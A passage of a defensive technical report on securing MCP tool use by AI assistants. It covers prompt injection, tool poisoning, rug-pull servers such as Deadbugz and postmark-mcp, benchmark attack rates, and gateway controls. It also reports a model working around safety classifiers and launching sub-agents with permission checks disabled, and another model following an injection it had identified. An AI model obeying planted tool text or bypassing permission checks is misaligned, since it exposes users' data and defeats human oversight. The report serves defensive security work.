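A host can separate the two more strictly by keeping the ticket's text away from the model that uses the tools. A second model with no tools reads the ticket and fills in a form with the pump's model number, its serial number and a fault chosen from a fixed list. The host checks the form and passes only the form to the main model. A hostile passage could still make the second model choose the wrong fault, but it couldn't send the main model a request for other customers' tickets, because the form has no field for one.

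This protection weakens if the form includes a free-text summary, because the summary can carry the hostile instruction. Many customers also describe problems that don't fit any list. The method therefore suits routine tickets better, and the manufacturer would have to send unusual ones to a person.

### Asking the user

A person reviewing each tool call could have stopped the GitHub leak. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each call by default, but Invariant says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes this as the researchers' suspicion, and they gave no count. The claim is still plausible, and it fits Tabata and Obuchi's point about constant prompts.

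Asking users fewer and more informative questions should work better. Blockchain News describes Safe Url, an OpenAI safeguard that detects when an assistant is about to send sensitive conversation data to a third party. It shows the user exactly what information would be sent and blocks the action unless the user confirms. The user is therefore questioned when a mistake could do harm, and ordinary reading is not interrupted. The safeguard works only if it detects the transfer.

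In the manufacturer's case, a prompt that showed only the recipient would be useless because the recipient is correct. The employee has to see the whole message and notice that it mentions somebody else's contract. The Sentry case is harder for a human reviewer, because a developer who sees a command that matches the advice in an error report may well approve it, especially if they had asked the agent to read the report.

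The host must also enforce the confirmation outside the model. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched sub-agents with permission checks disabled. In these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a model that treats a hidden instruction as part of the task could do the same for an attacker. The program that sends the e-mail should therefore refuse to send it without a recorded approval, whatever the model outputs.

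### Removing one of the three conditions

A calling company doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement if it removes one of the conditions for theft. The manufacturer could start by limiting the assistant's access to private data. When an employee asks about ticket 48213, the host can fix the `ticket_id` argument at 48213 for the rest of the task and reject any other value. OAuth scopes usually can't express this limit. Hostile instructions could then expose only what their writer already knew and any internal notes on that ticket. But the assistant could no longer look up how colleagues solved the same fault for another customer.

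Another option is to stop the assistant from sending data out. It could draft e-mails but have no tool for sending them, so that the employee reads each draft and sends it from an ordinary mail program. This takes the employee a little time on each reply and still depends on careful reading, but a hidden instruction can no longer get an e-mail sent without the employee. The host also has to block less obvious ways of sending data out, such as ticket comments that customers can read and tools that fetch any web address.

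A service department can rarely remove outsiders' text, because its job is to read it. Removal is more realistic for an assistant that handles payroll, for example, because the employer can keep it disconnected from tickets and public websites.

These measures aren't enough for coding agents, because a planted command can damage the developer's computer without sending anything. Running the agent in an isolated environment, without cloud keys or access to unrelated repositories, limits what such a command can reach. The agent may still need a key to test the code it is repairing, and a planted command could then use that key.

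## Tools that deceive or change after approval

In the case of ticket 48213, a stranger wrote the misleading text and an honest server passed it on. A tool provider can also write misleading text itself, in the tool definitions that the host adds to the model's context (the text the model works from). Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, examined the code of eleven frameworks for building agents and found that all eleven pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

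Researchers speak of *tool poisoning* when a definition contains instructions that make the model do something the user didn't ask for.

### How one vendor's definition affects another vendor's tool

Suppose the manufacturer adds a third server, a pressure-unit converter from a small company. Its tool definitions are now in the same context as those of the ticketing and e-mail companies. If the converter's description includes a false rule about where outgoing e-mail must go, the model may apply that rule the next time an employee sends a message.

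The client then calls the real e-mail server with the correct token, but addresses the e-mail to the wrong recipient. Nobody has called the converter, so it doesn't appear in a log of tool calls. Because the converter needs no access to anything, the manufacturer can't prevent the attack by giving it narrow scopes.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared three forms of this attack. The most successful changed one value, such as the recipient, in a call the user wanted, and worked in 46.7% of cases on average. Definitions that made the model call the wrong tool worked in 36.7%, and those that added an extra call to an otherwise normal task worked in 26.7%. A changed value is probably harder for a model to notice because the call still fits the request.

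Wang and colleagues also moved hostile texts from a benchmark for tool results into tool definitions. Against Qwen3-8b in its reasoning mode, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for definitions. A model's score against hostile tool results is therefore weak evidence of how it handles hostile definitions.

A vendor can mislead the host as well as the model. Tool definitions may carry labels called annotations, such as `readOnlyHint`, which marks a tool as changing nothing. Model Context Protocol (2026) says that these are only hints, and that clients must not trust them unless they trust the server. If a host skips the confirmation step for every tool labelled read-only, a vendor can exempt any of its tools by adding that label.

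### Three cases that need different remedies

It matters when the deception begins and where it sits:

| Case | What the customer could have seen at approval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is hostile from the start | The hostile text | A logging tool that Island found in a published package |
| The definition changes after approval, often called a *rug pull* | A harmless definition | Deadbugz, August 2026 |
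| The server's code changes and the definition stays the same | A harmless definition, which remains in place | postmark-mcp, September 2025 |

The table is written from the customer's point of view. Deadbugz's code contained the hostile text all along, but a customer who connected and looked at the tool list would have seen nothing wrong.

### A package update that copied e-mail

Postmark is a service companies use to send e-mail. On 15 September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The developer had copied the code of Postmark's real MCP server from GitHub. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News, added one line that sent the developer a blind copy of every outgoing message.

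The tool still sent e-mail, so its definition didn't need to change. The model couldn't detect the extra recipient, because the package added it after the model had written the arguments for the call.

The security company Koi found the change when its scanning software flagged the new version, and called the package the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. This didn't affect copies already installed, so customers had to remove the package themselves and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by e-mail.

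Koi's figures for the damage are estimates. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as one organisation:

1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organisations

Koi then assumed 10 to 50 e-mails a day from each organisation, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied e-mails a day. Only the download figure is a count, and it doesn't show how many organisations used the package, because one company can download it many times. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. The true number of stolen e-mails could be far outside Koi's range.

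Koi also says developers came to rely on the tool during its 15 clean versions, but by The Hacker News' dates that period lasted two days. Anyone who installed the newest version after 17 September got the malicious code immediately, so most victims were probably deceived by a fake package with a trusted name, rather than by a tool they already trusted. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package, so a customer who had asked Postmark whether it was genuine would have avoided every version.

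### A server that waited for three calls

Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported a different approach on 12 August 2026. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both worked normally at first, but the server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, it returned different text when the client asked for the server's tools or prompt templates (ready-made instructions that an MCP server can also offer). The new text contained instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for passwords, cloud credentials and similar secrets, and to hide the search from the user.

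A reviewer who tried each tool only once would have seen only the harmless version. Fogel's team made three harmless text requests, received the altered text and matched it to the server's public source code.

The campaign spread through GitHub pull requests. On 10 August, one account sent 23 of them to unrelated software projects within 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's MCP settings, four pointed to a hidden file on the developer's own computer, and two were submissions to directories or lists. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed and four were open. Nobody had merged any through GitHub's normal process.

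Fogel's report is good evidence that somebody tried this attack on real projects, but it gives no evidence that the attack worked. No victims are publicly known, and Fogel reports no stolen data, although someone could have connected to the server in another way. Fogel also doesn't test whether a current model would have obeyed the altered text.

Deadbugz's counter could still work under the new version of Model Context Protocol. Tool lists are no longer supposed to vary from connection to connection, but a hostile server can ignore that rule and keep its own count of each client's calls.

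It isn't clear how common such changes are. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of internet-facing servers, notes that the work which formally described the rug pull included no large-scale measurement.

### What tests show about models and clients

MCPTox (Wang et al.) was the first large test of tool poisoning, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. It ran 1,348 hostile test cases, built on 45 real servers with 353 tools, against 20 model settings, some of which were the same model with reasoning switched on or off. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of cases on average and in 72.8% with OpenAI's o1-mini, the worst performer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases.

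The study found that more capable models were often easier to mislead, because they followed instructions better. For example, attacks on Qwen3-32b succeeded 58.5% of the time with reasoning enabled and 23.7% without it. Newer models don't fit that pattern well.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) compares seven clients, each tested with four poisoned tools in November 2025. One tool tried to read secret files, one to log the user's activity, one to create a misleading link and one to run a script from the internet.

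| Client | Model | Safe | Partly safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | 0 | 0 | 4 |

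Five of the seven clients did not check definitions before accepting them, and the other two checked only in part. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but their results don't establish that. The three clients that ran only Sonnet 4.5 got the same totals, while Cursor, which did worst, ran other models. In many of the safe results, the model refused and the client did nothing. Two other results were safe because a terminal can't show a disguised link. Cursor and Cline ran the script only when the user explicitly told them to, so those two failures are less serious than they look. All of these clients have had a year of updates since.

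A newer test by Shaikh and Montaruli separates the two factors better. In July 2026, they ran 18 models on 45 attack scenarios through each of eleven frameworks and through OpenAI's interface without a framework, for a total of 9,720 combinations. MCPTox counted an attack as successful when the model proposed a harmful call, but in this test the tools ran, and a separate server recorded whether data reached the attacker.

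Excluding errors and unsupported combinations, 2,113 of 9,215 attacks (22.9%) succeeded. The attacker's server received a request in 742 of the successes, and in 255 of those the request contained the planted secret. Most of the other successes were calls to tools that the attacker's own MCP server only simulated, so no request could arrive. The 22.9% covers more than poisoned definitions, because some scenarios put the hostile text in tool results.

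The model made the largest difference:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Nine of the twelve setups had overall rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Pydantic AI did better, at 16.6%, because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because it rarely completed the calls that would have sent data out. Neither framework designed this behavior to prevent tool poisoning.

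DeepSeek-R1's rate should be read with some caution because the same model failed 70.9% of the time in MCPTox. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well each model did its ordinary tasks, so a model that rarely managed to use the tools would also look safe. They also took their scenarios from published attacks, and newer models may have seen similar ones in training.

Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from carrying it out. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten cases, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then still followed the instruction.

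### What scans of published servers find

Scans cover far more servers than these tests, but most of their findings are only reasons to look closer. Island's *Your AI Can Be Given Secret Instructions in Plain English* (2026) reports that a July scan of 33,563 published server builds, with 475,865 tools, produced at least one finding in 49% of the builds. Island, which makes a browser for companies, says these are not confirmed vulnerabilities. A build can be flagged because it can run commands, which many useful tools have to do.

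A much smaller share of builds, about 3.3% or roughly 1,100, showed signs relevant to tool poisoning, meaning instructions or output that could manipulate the model or the user. Island describes even this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it partly depends on judging whether a description is manipulative or just persuasive.

A marketing-analytics server contained an instruction to log conversations without telling the user. Island read the whole package and found no theft; it found that the tool saved the model's own summaries in a local file and did not send them anywhere. A customer would still have good reason to reject the package because of the hidden instruction.

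Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, scanned 10,121 servers with a program that produced 27,123 reports of security flaws. They checked 150 of these reports, from 100 servers, by hand and confirmed 124, or about 83%. That is a good rate for an automated scanner, but the other reports remain unconfirmed. A confirmed flaw is also usually a mistake by an honest developer, so neither scan shows how many servers are hostile.

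### What each remedy catches

No single remedy covers all three cases:

| Remedy | Definition hostile from the start | Definition changed after approval | Code changed, definition the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before installation | Often | Only if the source code reveals it | Only if the reviewer repeats it for each update |
| Fixed package version | No | Yes, if the definition is part of a local package | Yes, for local code until the next update |
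| Comparison with an approved definition | No | Yes | No |
| Signing | Only impersonation | Only changes by someone without the key | Only changes by someone without the key |
| Registry | Only if it checks entries | Only if it keeps checking | Only after someone reports the problem |
| Server card | No | Only if someone compares it with an approved copy | No |

**Review.** Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for command-like phrases, encoded text and unusually long descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless definitions. If the manufacturer's 12 servers offered 20 tools each, the scanner would raise about 17 false alarms among 240 tools at that rate, which one person could check in an afternoon. The attacks it missed are a bigger problem, and some had no hostile text in the description. A scanner is therefore a useful first filter,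 but someone still has to read the definitions of any server that will share an assistant with sensitive tools.

**Pinned versions.** If a customer pins a local package to one version, an update can't replace it until someone decides to upgrade. Someone who had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would have been safe from the added line. But only people who installed the package in its first two days could have done that without deliberately choosing an older version. Customers usually can't pin the version of a remote server.

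Pinned software can also change its behaviour if it relies on an outside service. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven began to give different responses although their version numbers hadn't changed. The paper doesn't present these changes as attacks, and the sample is small, but the results show that a version number doesn't fully determine what a tool returns.

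**Comparing definitions.** This is the most direct remedy for a rug pull. When an administrator approves a tool, the host or gateway stores a fingerprint of its definition:

fingerprint = SHA-256(name, description, argument format, annotations)

Each time the client fetches the tool list, the host recomputes each tool's fingerprint. If a fingerprint differs from the stored one, the host withholds the tool from the model until someone has read and approved the new text. It also withholds any tool with no stored fingerprint until someone approves it, because otherwise a server could avoid the check by adding a new tool. The host should compare tools one by one, because different employees may legitimately receive different lists.

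Fogel recommends comparing fingerprints of tool descriptions, which would have caught Deadbugz's altered descriptions. Deadbugz also changed its prompt templates, so the host would have to fingerprint those too. The check must run on every fetch, because a comparison made only at installation would have come before the third call and missed the changes.

*ChainWatch* (2026) points out that MCP gives clients no built-in way to detect a changed definition, and none of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined had added one. When they reported the problem, the maintainers of MCP's development kit rejected the report, arguing that the host should review tool calls because the attacker controls any notification of a change. That is a fair objection to relying on notifications, but a client can detect a change without one by checking the definition against a stored fingerprint. Reviewing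 calls is also harder when the reviewer can't see that the tool's definition has changed.

The other vendors rejected similar reports. LangChain replied that its library should pass on exactly what the server provides. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. Both positions leave the calling company to check what the server provides.

Huang and colleagues propose that publishers sign their tool definitions and that clients verify the signature before accepting a tool. A signature shows who published something and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the publisher is honest. The developer of postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the malicious one, so signing would have helped only customers who knew to insist on Postmark's own signature.

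**Registries.** A registry is a catalogue of servers, and its value depends on who checks the entries. In a separate investigation, Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. More than 800 posed as MCP servers or skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, and these appeared over 600 times in public registries and catalogues. When the researchers asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a Walmart MCP server, both recommended a malicious repository. Among packages with an identifiable owner, 92% had no link to an organisation that GitHub had verified, although Island notes that such a link proves only control of a domain. A company gets more protection from its own short list of approved servers than from a public registry, provided someone maintains the list.

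A **server card** is a proposed public file that describes a server, so that a client or registry can learn about it without connecting. An IETF draft on discovery traces the idea to two proposals within the MCP project. The developer blog MCP Playground reports that the proposal has changed form twice and that parts of it are still unsettled. Cards should make servers easier to find and compare, but the provider writes the card, so a hostile provider can describe a harmful server as harmless.

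The hardest case is when a tool's code changes but its definition does not, especially on a remote server. Chen and colleagues' method, ProbeID, records a tool's responses to a set of test inputs when the tool is approved. Later it secretly repeats some of these inputs and compares the answers. In a trial with an agent, this reduced the number of tasks affected by a replaced tool from 15 of 16 to 9.

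ProbeID can't detect an action that leaves the response unchanged. It would have missed postmark-mcp, which presumably returned the same confirmation whether or not it had added a blind copy to the e-mail. Limiting the package's network access would probably have failed too, because the copy went out through the same mail service as the original. The extra recipient appeared in e-mail logs, where Koi advised customers to look for it.

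### The dispute over launching local servers

These checks on definitions come too late if the harm occurs when the server starts. To start a local server, the host runs a command from its settings. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this design a critical flaw in MCP itself. The host's software runs whatever command it receives, even one that doesn't start an MCP server. According to SecurityWeek, the user may see an error message even though the command has already run.

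OX reported the problem to Anthropic, which declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. OX estimated that up to 200,000 servers might be open to the attack, which doesn't mean that anyone has broken into them.

Anthropic has a point, because a program that starts other programs has to run commands. This becomes dangerous when an outsider can influence the command, for example through a settings page open to the internet or a pull request that a developer accepts without reading. Four of the Deadbugz pull requests tried to add such a command. But many products build on the official kits, and their developers may not realise that a field for a server's settings can run any program. The mistake does occur in practice, since Shaikh and Montaruli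 report that OX's work led to 14 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed. Hosts would start servers only from a fixed description of the program instead of a free-form command, and would block high-risk programs by default. Developers would have to switch on a mode labelled dangerous to build commands from changing input. Marketplaces would require descriptions signed by verified developers.

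The first two changes would protect products whose developers never thought about the problem, which is a good reason to make them the default. These changes would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because a customer who wanted that package would have approved the command that started it. A calling company can get much of the same protection by letting only administrators edit MCP settings and allowing only commands it has approved.

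## What a gateway can enforce before a call is sent

A list of approved servers controls which servers an assistant can connect to, but not the calls it makes once connected. A company can control those calls by routing them through a gateway that applies the company's rules before sending each request.

MCP doesn't define how a gateway should behave, so for now each gateway product has its own rules. In a roadmap from before the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed gateway behaviour among the problems that companies kept running into. The maintainers called this area the least defined of their four priorities and expected most solutions to be optional extensions.

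### Where a gateway can sit

A company can control a call inside the client, on the network or at the server, as Gerstenhaber and Johnson, in *How Cloudflare detects MCP traffic and helps secure it*, explain. On the network, it can run the gateway itself or buy one as a service. For the pump manufacturer, that gives four options:

| Position | What the gateway can read | What it can decide | What it misses |
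|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | Server, tool and arguments, before encryption | Whether to send the call, ask the employee or remove data first | Calls from clients without the control |
| Manufacturer's network edge | Requests from every client on the network, after decryption | Which servers, tools and arguments to allow | Local servers and devices outside the network |
| Outside vendor | Any traffic the manufacturer routes through the vendor | The same as at the network edge | Local servers and direct connections to providers |
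| Ticketing company | The verified token and the parsed arguments | Whether this caller may use this tool on this ticket | The employee's request and calls to other companies |

A control on the employee's computer acts earliest and is the only one of the four that can check calls to local servers. But the manufacturer has to set it up separately in every client its staff use, whereas a network gateway applies one set of rules to all those clients.

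Cloudflare, where Gerstenhaber and Johnson work, also puts controls in its internal MCP servers. Its WriteGuard system gives each tool a risk level. It lets reads through, records which agent made each permitted change, and blocks critical actions before they run. Employees can't avoid it by switching clients. The manufacturer can't install anything similar at the ticketing company, so it has to rely on the controls that company has built.

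A gateway on the employee's computer can introduce a risk if it also starts local servers. An attacker who runs code in the client's web interface could use the gateway's credential to start other programs. The Model Context Protocol guidance therefore recommends that such gateways isolate the programs they start and log each use.

### Identifying the employee and the agent

A gateway checks a token because it can't rely on the name a client reports for itself. *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit team, has the gateway issue each agent a session token that lasts an hour by default. These sessions belong to the gateway, so MCP's removal of its own sessions doesn't affect them.

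The session record must name the agent but can leave out the user. The gateway counts calls by agent, so each employee's assistant needs its own ID. If all 500 of the manufacturer's employees used the assistant under one agent ID, they would share the default allowance of 100 calls every five minutes.

The specification also covers server identity. By default, the gateway refuses unencrypted connections and servers that have no authentication. The authentication rule would exclude the roughly 40% of remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found to lack it.

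Messages between the agent and the gateway can carry a signature, a timestamp and a single-use random value. The gateway rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that repeat a value, so a copied message is of little use. Both sides need the same secret key, which an outside provider wouldn't normally have, so this mainly protects messages inside the company.

### Filtering the list of tools

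In December 2025, Red Hat described a gateway that puts several MCP servers behind one address. Without a filter, an assistant that asked it for tools would receive every tool on every server. The gateway shortens the list in three steps:

1. An authorization component checks the employee's token and reads which tools the employee may use. Keycloak, the identity provider in this design, stores each permitted tool as a role.
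2. The component writes the permitted tools into a signed document that is valid for 300 seconds, and attaches it to the request.
3. The part of the gateway that holds the tool lists verifies the signature and returns only the permitted tools.

For a member of the manufacturer's service staff, the document might contain:

```json
{
  "ticketing": ["get_ticket", "search_tickets"],
  "email": ["create_draft", "send_email"]
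}
```

Without the signature, a client could write its own list and attach that instead.

A shorter list gives the model fewer tools to misuse. It also keeps a poisoned definition away from employees who don't need the tool. But a client can still call a tool that isn't on its list, so Red Hat's gateway checks the employee's permission again on every call. A gateway that tailors lists to individuals should also mark them "private", even if the provider marked the original "public".

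### Allowing or refusing a named tool

When a call arrives, Microsoft's gateway runs four checks in a fixed order:

1. It refuses the call if the tool is on the deny list.
2. It refuses the call if there is an allow list and the tool isn't on it.
3. If the tool is marked as sensitive, it asks for approval and refuses the call unless it gets it.
4. It refuses the call if the agent has used up its allowance.

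A call that passes all four goes to the server. Suppose the manufacturer sets these rules:

```text
denied_tools       delete_ticket
allowed_tools      get_ticket, search_tickets, create_draft, send_email
sensitive_tools    send_email
rate limit         100 calls per 300 seconds for each agent
```

They lead to these decisions:

| Call | Deciding check | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| `get_ticket` for ticket 48213 | None refuses it | Allowed |
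| `delete_ticket` for ticket 48213 | Deny list | Refused |
| `send_email` with the reply | Sensitive tool | Held for approval |
| `get_ticket`, as the agent's 101st call in five minutes | Rate limit | Refused until earlier calls drop out of the count |

The allow list alone would have stopped `delete_ticket`. The deny list takes priority, so it would still block the tool if somebody later added it to the allow list by mistake.

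The gateway's defaults are less strict than the specification's principles, under which an unknown agent has no access to tools until somebody grants it. The allow list is empty by default, and an empty list permits every tool, so the gateway blocks no tools until the company fills in its lists.

Tool names can also be ambiguous, because two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. Microsoft's design allows a separate policy for each server. Red Hat's gateway puts the server's name in front of the tool's name, so a code-review tool called `analyze_pr` becomes `codereview_analyze_pr`.

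Microsoft requires every component to refuse when something goes wrong, but its vulnerability lookup doesn't meet that standard. The lookup searches a public database for known flaws in the servers' software. If the lookup can't reach the database, it returns the same empty result as for a server with no known flaws, and only the log shows the difference.

### Checking the arguments

A rule based on an e-mail tool's name treats every e-mail alike. To tell e-mails apart, the gateway has to check the call's arguments. The NSA recommends checking every call for malformed input, missing fields, excessive size and values outside the expected range.

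A gateway can do much of this with a schema, which is a machine-readable description of valid arguments. The provider publishes one with each tool, but the manufacturer can apply a stricter one:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 254 },
    "subject": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 },
    "body": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 5000 }
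  },
  "required": ["to", "subject", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The last line rejects any argument that the schema doesn't list, so the model can't add a blind copy even if the e-mail company's tool supports one. The limit on the body allows an ordinary reply and blocks a hundred copied tickets, but a reply that leaks a single contract price would still pass.

Microsoft checks arguments in a server component separate from the gateway's four checks. This component also refuses calls from agents with a low trust score and pauses a tool after five failures in a row. It removes and logs any arguments that the schema doesn't list, so a call that adds an unlisted blind-copy field still goes ahead, without the copy. Refusing the whole call would be safer, because an unexpected recipient may mean the rest of the message is wrong too.

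This filter checks argument names but not their values. The component also limits the arguments to 1,048,576 bytes. At 2,000 bytes per ticket, one call could carry about 524 tickets, so the limit prevents overload but does little to prevent data theft.

Some argument rules depend on the task. For example, the host can restrict the assistant to ticket 48213, but a gateway could do so only if the host sent it the ticket number for the task.

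### Limiting the number of calls

Gerstenhaber and Johnson point out that an agent can repeat a wrong decision thousands of times before anyone notices. A rate limit reduces the damage even if the gateway cannot detect the mistake.

Microsoft's gateway stores the time of each call. When a new call arrives at time *t*, the gateway allows it if:

number of earlier calls between *t* − 300 seconds and *t* < 100

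This is called a sliding window. A simpler counter that restarts every five minutes would let an agent make 100 calls just before the restart and 100 just after it. The sliding window prevents this, but an agent that has been idle for five minutes can still make 100 calls in one second. Microsoft therefore exaggerates when it calls the method free of burst spikes.

The default limit of 100 calls per five minutes allows 28,800 calls a day. An assistant following a hidden instruction could read that many tickets in a day without exceeding the limit. The default therefore helps more against an agent stuck in a loop than against someone stealing data slowly.

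All of an agent's calls also count toward one limit, although reading a ticket and sending an e-mail carry different risks. A separate limit of, say, 20 e-mails an hour per employee would protect the manufacturer's customers better without slowing down ordinary searches.

### Asking a person

For a sensitive tool, Microsoft's gateway passes the agent's ID, the tool's name and the arguments to an approval function that the company supplies, so the reviewer can see the whole e-mail. The function returns "approved", "denied" or "pending", and the gateway sends the call only if it is "approved". If it is "pending", the client has to resend the call once somebody has decided.

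The gateway should tie an approval to the exact arguments. Otherwise, the assistant could get approval for one message and send a different one.

If the gateway is the only route to the e-mail company, an approval step in the gateway is harder to bypass than a prompt in the assistant, because the model can't avoid it by launching a sub-agent or changing the host's settings.

The cost is people's time. Suppose 50 service employees each send 30 replies a day and a careful check takes 20 seconds:

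50 × 30 × 20 seconds = 30,000 seconds, or more than eight hours a day

At that volume, reviewers will probably stop reading. Microsoft's gateway can make this worse because it asks for approval before it applies the rate limit, so an assistant stuck in a loop could send its reviewer an unlimited number of requests. Microsoft's specification also requires every call to count against the limit, but because the order of checks is fixed, a call waiting for approval never reaches that step. Moving the rate limit ahead of the approval step would protect reviewers as well as providers.

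The usual way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Microsoft says its IT department requires approval before an agent writes, deletes or changes settings, but not before it reads. If an agent behaves strangely, the department can block destructive actions and still allow reads, instead of shutting everything down.

The manufacturer could hold only e-mails to new recipients, but that would miss the leak through ticket 48213, because the reply goes to the intended customer.

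### Getting a token for the provider

The client sends a token to the gateway, and the ticketing server also needs one. The gateway's design determines whether the same token can serve for both.

A *transparent* gateway has no MCP address of its own. The client addresses its request to the ticketing server and attaches a token for that server. The gateway decrypts the request, checks it and sends it on unchanged. The token reaches the server it names, so the audience check passes. The gateway also has to leave the provider's replies intact. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) warns that if the gateway removes the `WWW-Authenticate` header from a refusal, the client can't find out which scope it lacks.

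Other gateways present themselves to the client as an MCP server. Red Hat's design works this way, because its gateway combines the tools of several servers. MCP's ban on token passthrough then applies to the gateway itself. It may accept only tokens meant for it, and it can't forward them, so each call needs two tokens:

```text
Client to gateway:              aud = GATEWAY-URL
Gateway to ticketing server:    aud = TICKETING-SERVER-URL
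```

The second token makes the gateway an OAuth client of the ticketing company. If the gateway uses one fixed client identifier for all its callers, it must get separate approval for each MCP client to avoid becoming a confused deputy. It also needs a token for each employee, because with one shared account the ticketing company couldn't apply each person's permissions, and every call would seem to come from the same user.

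Red Hat's gateway gets the second token through a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange:

1. The gateway sends the employee's token to Keycloak and names the target server.
2. Keycloak returns a new token that identifies the same employee but is valid only at that server.
3. The gateway checks the new token's audience and confirms that the employee may use the tool.
4. The gateway replaces the original token with the new one and sends the call.

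If Keycloak returns nothing, the sample configuration falls back to the original token. In Red Hat's example, that token lists several servers, and the audience check in the third step prevents passthrough by rejecting any such token.

For incoming calls, the sample configuration checks who issued the employee's token, but not whether the token names the gateway as its intended recipient. A company that copied the configuration would have to add the second check to comply with MCP.

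Keycloak can issue the second token only for servers that trust it. This works for a company's internal servers, but the ticketing company relies on a login company that the manufacturer doesn't control. To call the ticketing company's server, the gateway would need the ID-JAG exchange or a credential that the employee had obtained earlier.

In Red Hat's example, a developer named Alice keeps a GitHub access key in Vault, a storage system for secrets. When her assistant calls a GitHub tool, the gateway fetches the key and attaches it to the request without exposing it to Alice or the assistant. However, such keys often stay valid much longer than an exchanged token.

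### What the headers reveal

Red Hat published its gateway design before MCP had standard headers for the method and tool name, so the gateway reads the request body and writes the tool's name into a custom header. In MCP version 2026-07-28, the client sends the method and tool name in the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers.

A gateway can use these two headers to let `tools/list` through, refuse `delete_ticket` or count calls to `send_email`. This makes tool rules practical on equipment companies already own. Nine of 11 popular rate-limiting products can use headers in their rules, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the two headers. The gateway still has to decrypt the connection, because encryption covers the headers as well as the body.

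A provider can also mark arguments for clients to copy into headers. If the ticketing company marked an argument called `region`, a request for European tickets might carry the header `Mcp-Param-Region: eu-west`. Providers shouldn't mark arguments that contain personal data, because network equipment often logs headers.

Each decision needs different information:

| Decision | What the gateway has to read |
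|---|---|
| Refuse `delete_ticket` at the ticketing company | Server address and `Mcp-Name` |
| Limit each employee to 20 e-mails an hour | `Mcp-Name` and the verified token |
| Send European requests to a European server | `Mcp-Param-Region`, if the provider has marked it |
| Allow only ticket 48213 | Body, unless the provider has marked `ticket_id` |
| Check an e-mail's recipient or text | Body |
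| Show a reviewer the whole message | Body |

Header rules are only reliable if the headers match the body. If a compromised client writes `get_ticket` in the header and `delete_ticket` in the body, a gateway that reads only the header would allow the request, and a server that reads only the body would delete the ticket. Model Context Protocol's *StandardHeaderValidator* documentation gives this as the reason for checking that the two match, since a caller could otherwise "show a gateway one request and the server another".

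The server must therefore refuse the request with HTTP status 400 and an error like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "error": {
    "code": -32020,
    "message": "Header mismatch: Mcp-Name header value 'get_ticket' does not match body value 'delete_ticket'"
  }
}
```

The manufacturer's header rules therefore depend on a check at the ticketing company. If the ticketing server skips that check, the gateway can't tell from the headers alone. For tools that can do serious damage, the gateway should read the body itself and compare it with the headers. A gateway that renames tools, as Red Hat's does, must also update the header when it restores the original name in the body, or the provider will refuse the call.

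Older protocol versions don't require the comparison. Model Context Protocol recommends that a gateway with header rules refuse older requests, and Körbächer suggests sending them through a body check instead. Körbächer's sample configuration leaves a gap because it checks the version only on the route for requests with a European region header. An older client doesn't send that header, so its request takes the default route, which has no version check.

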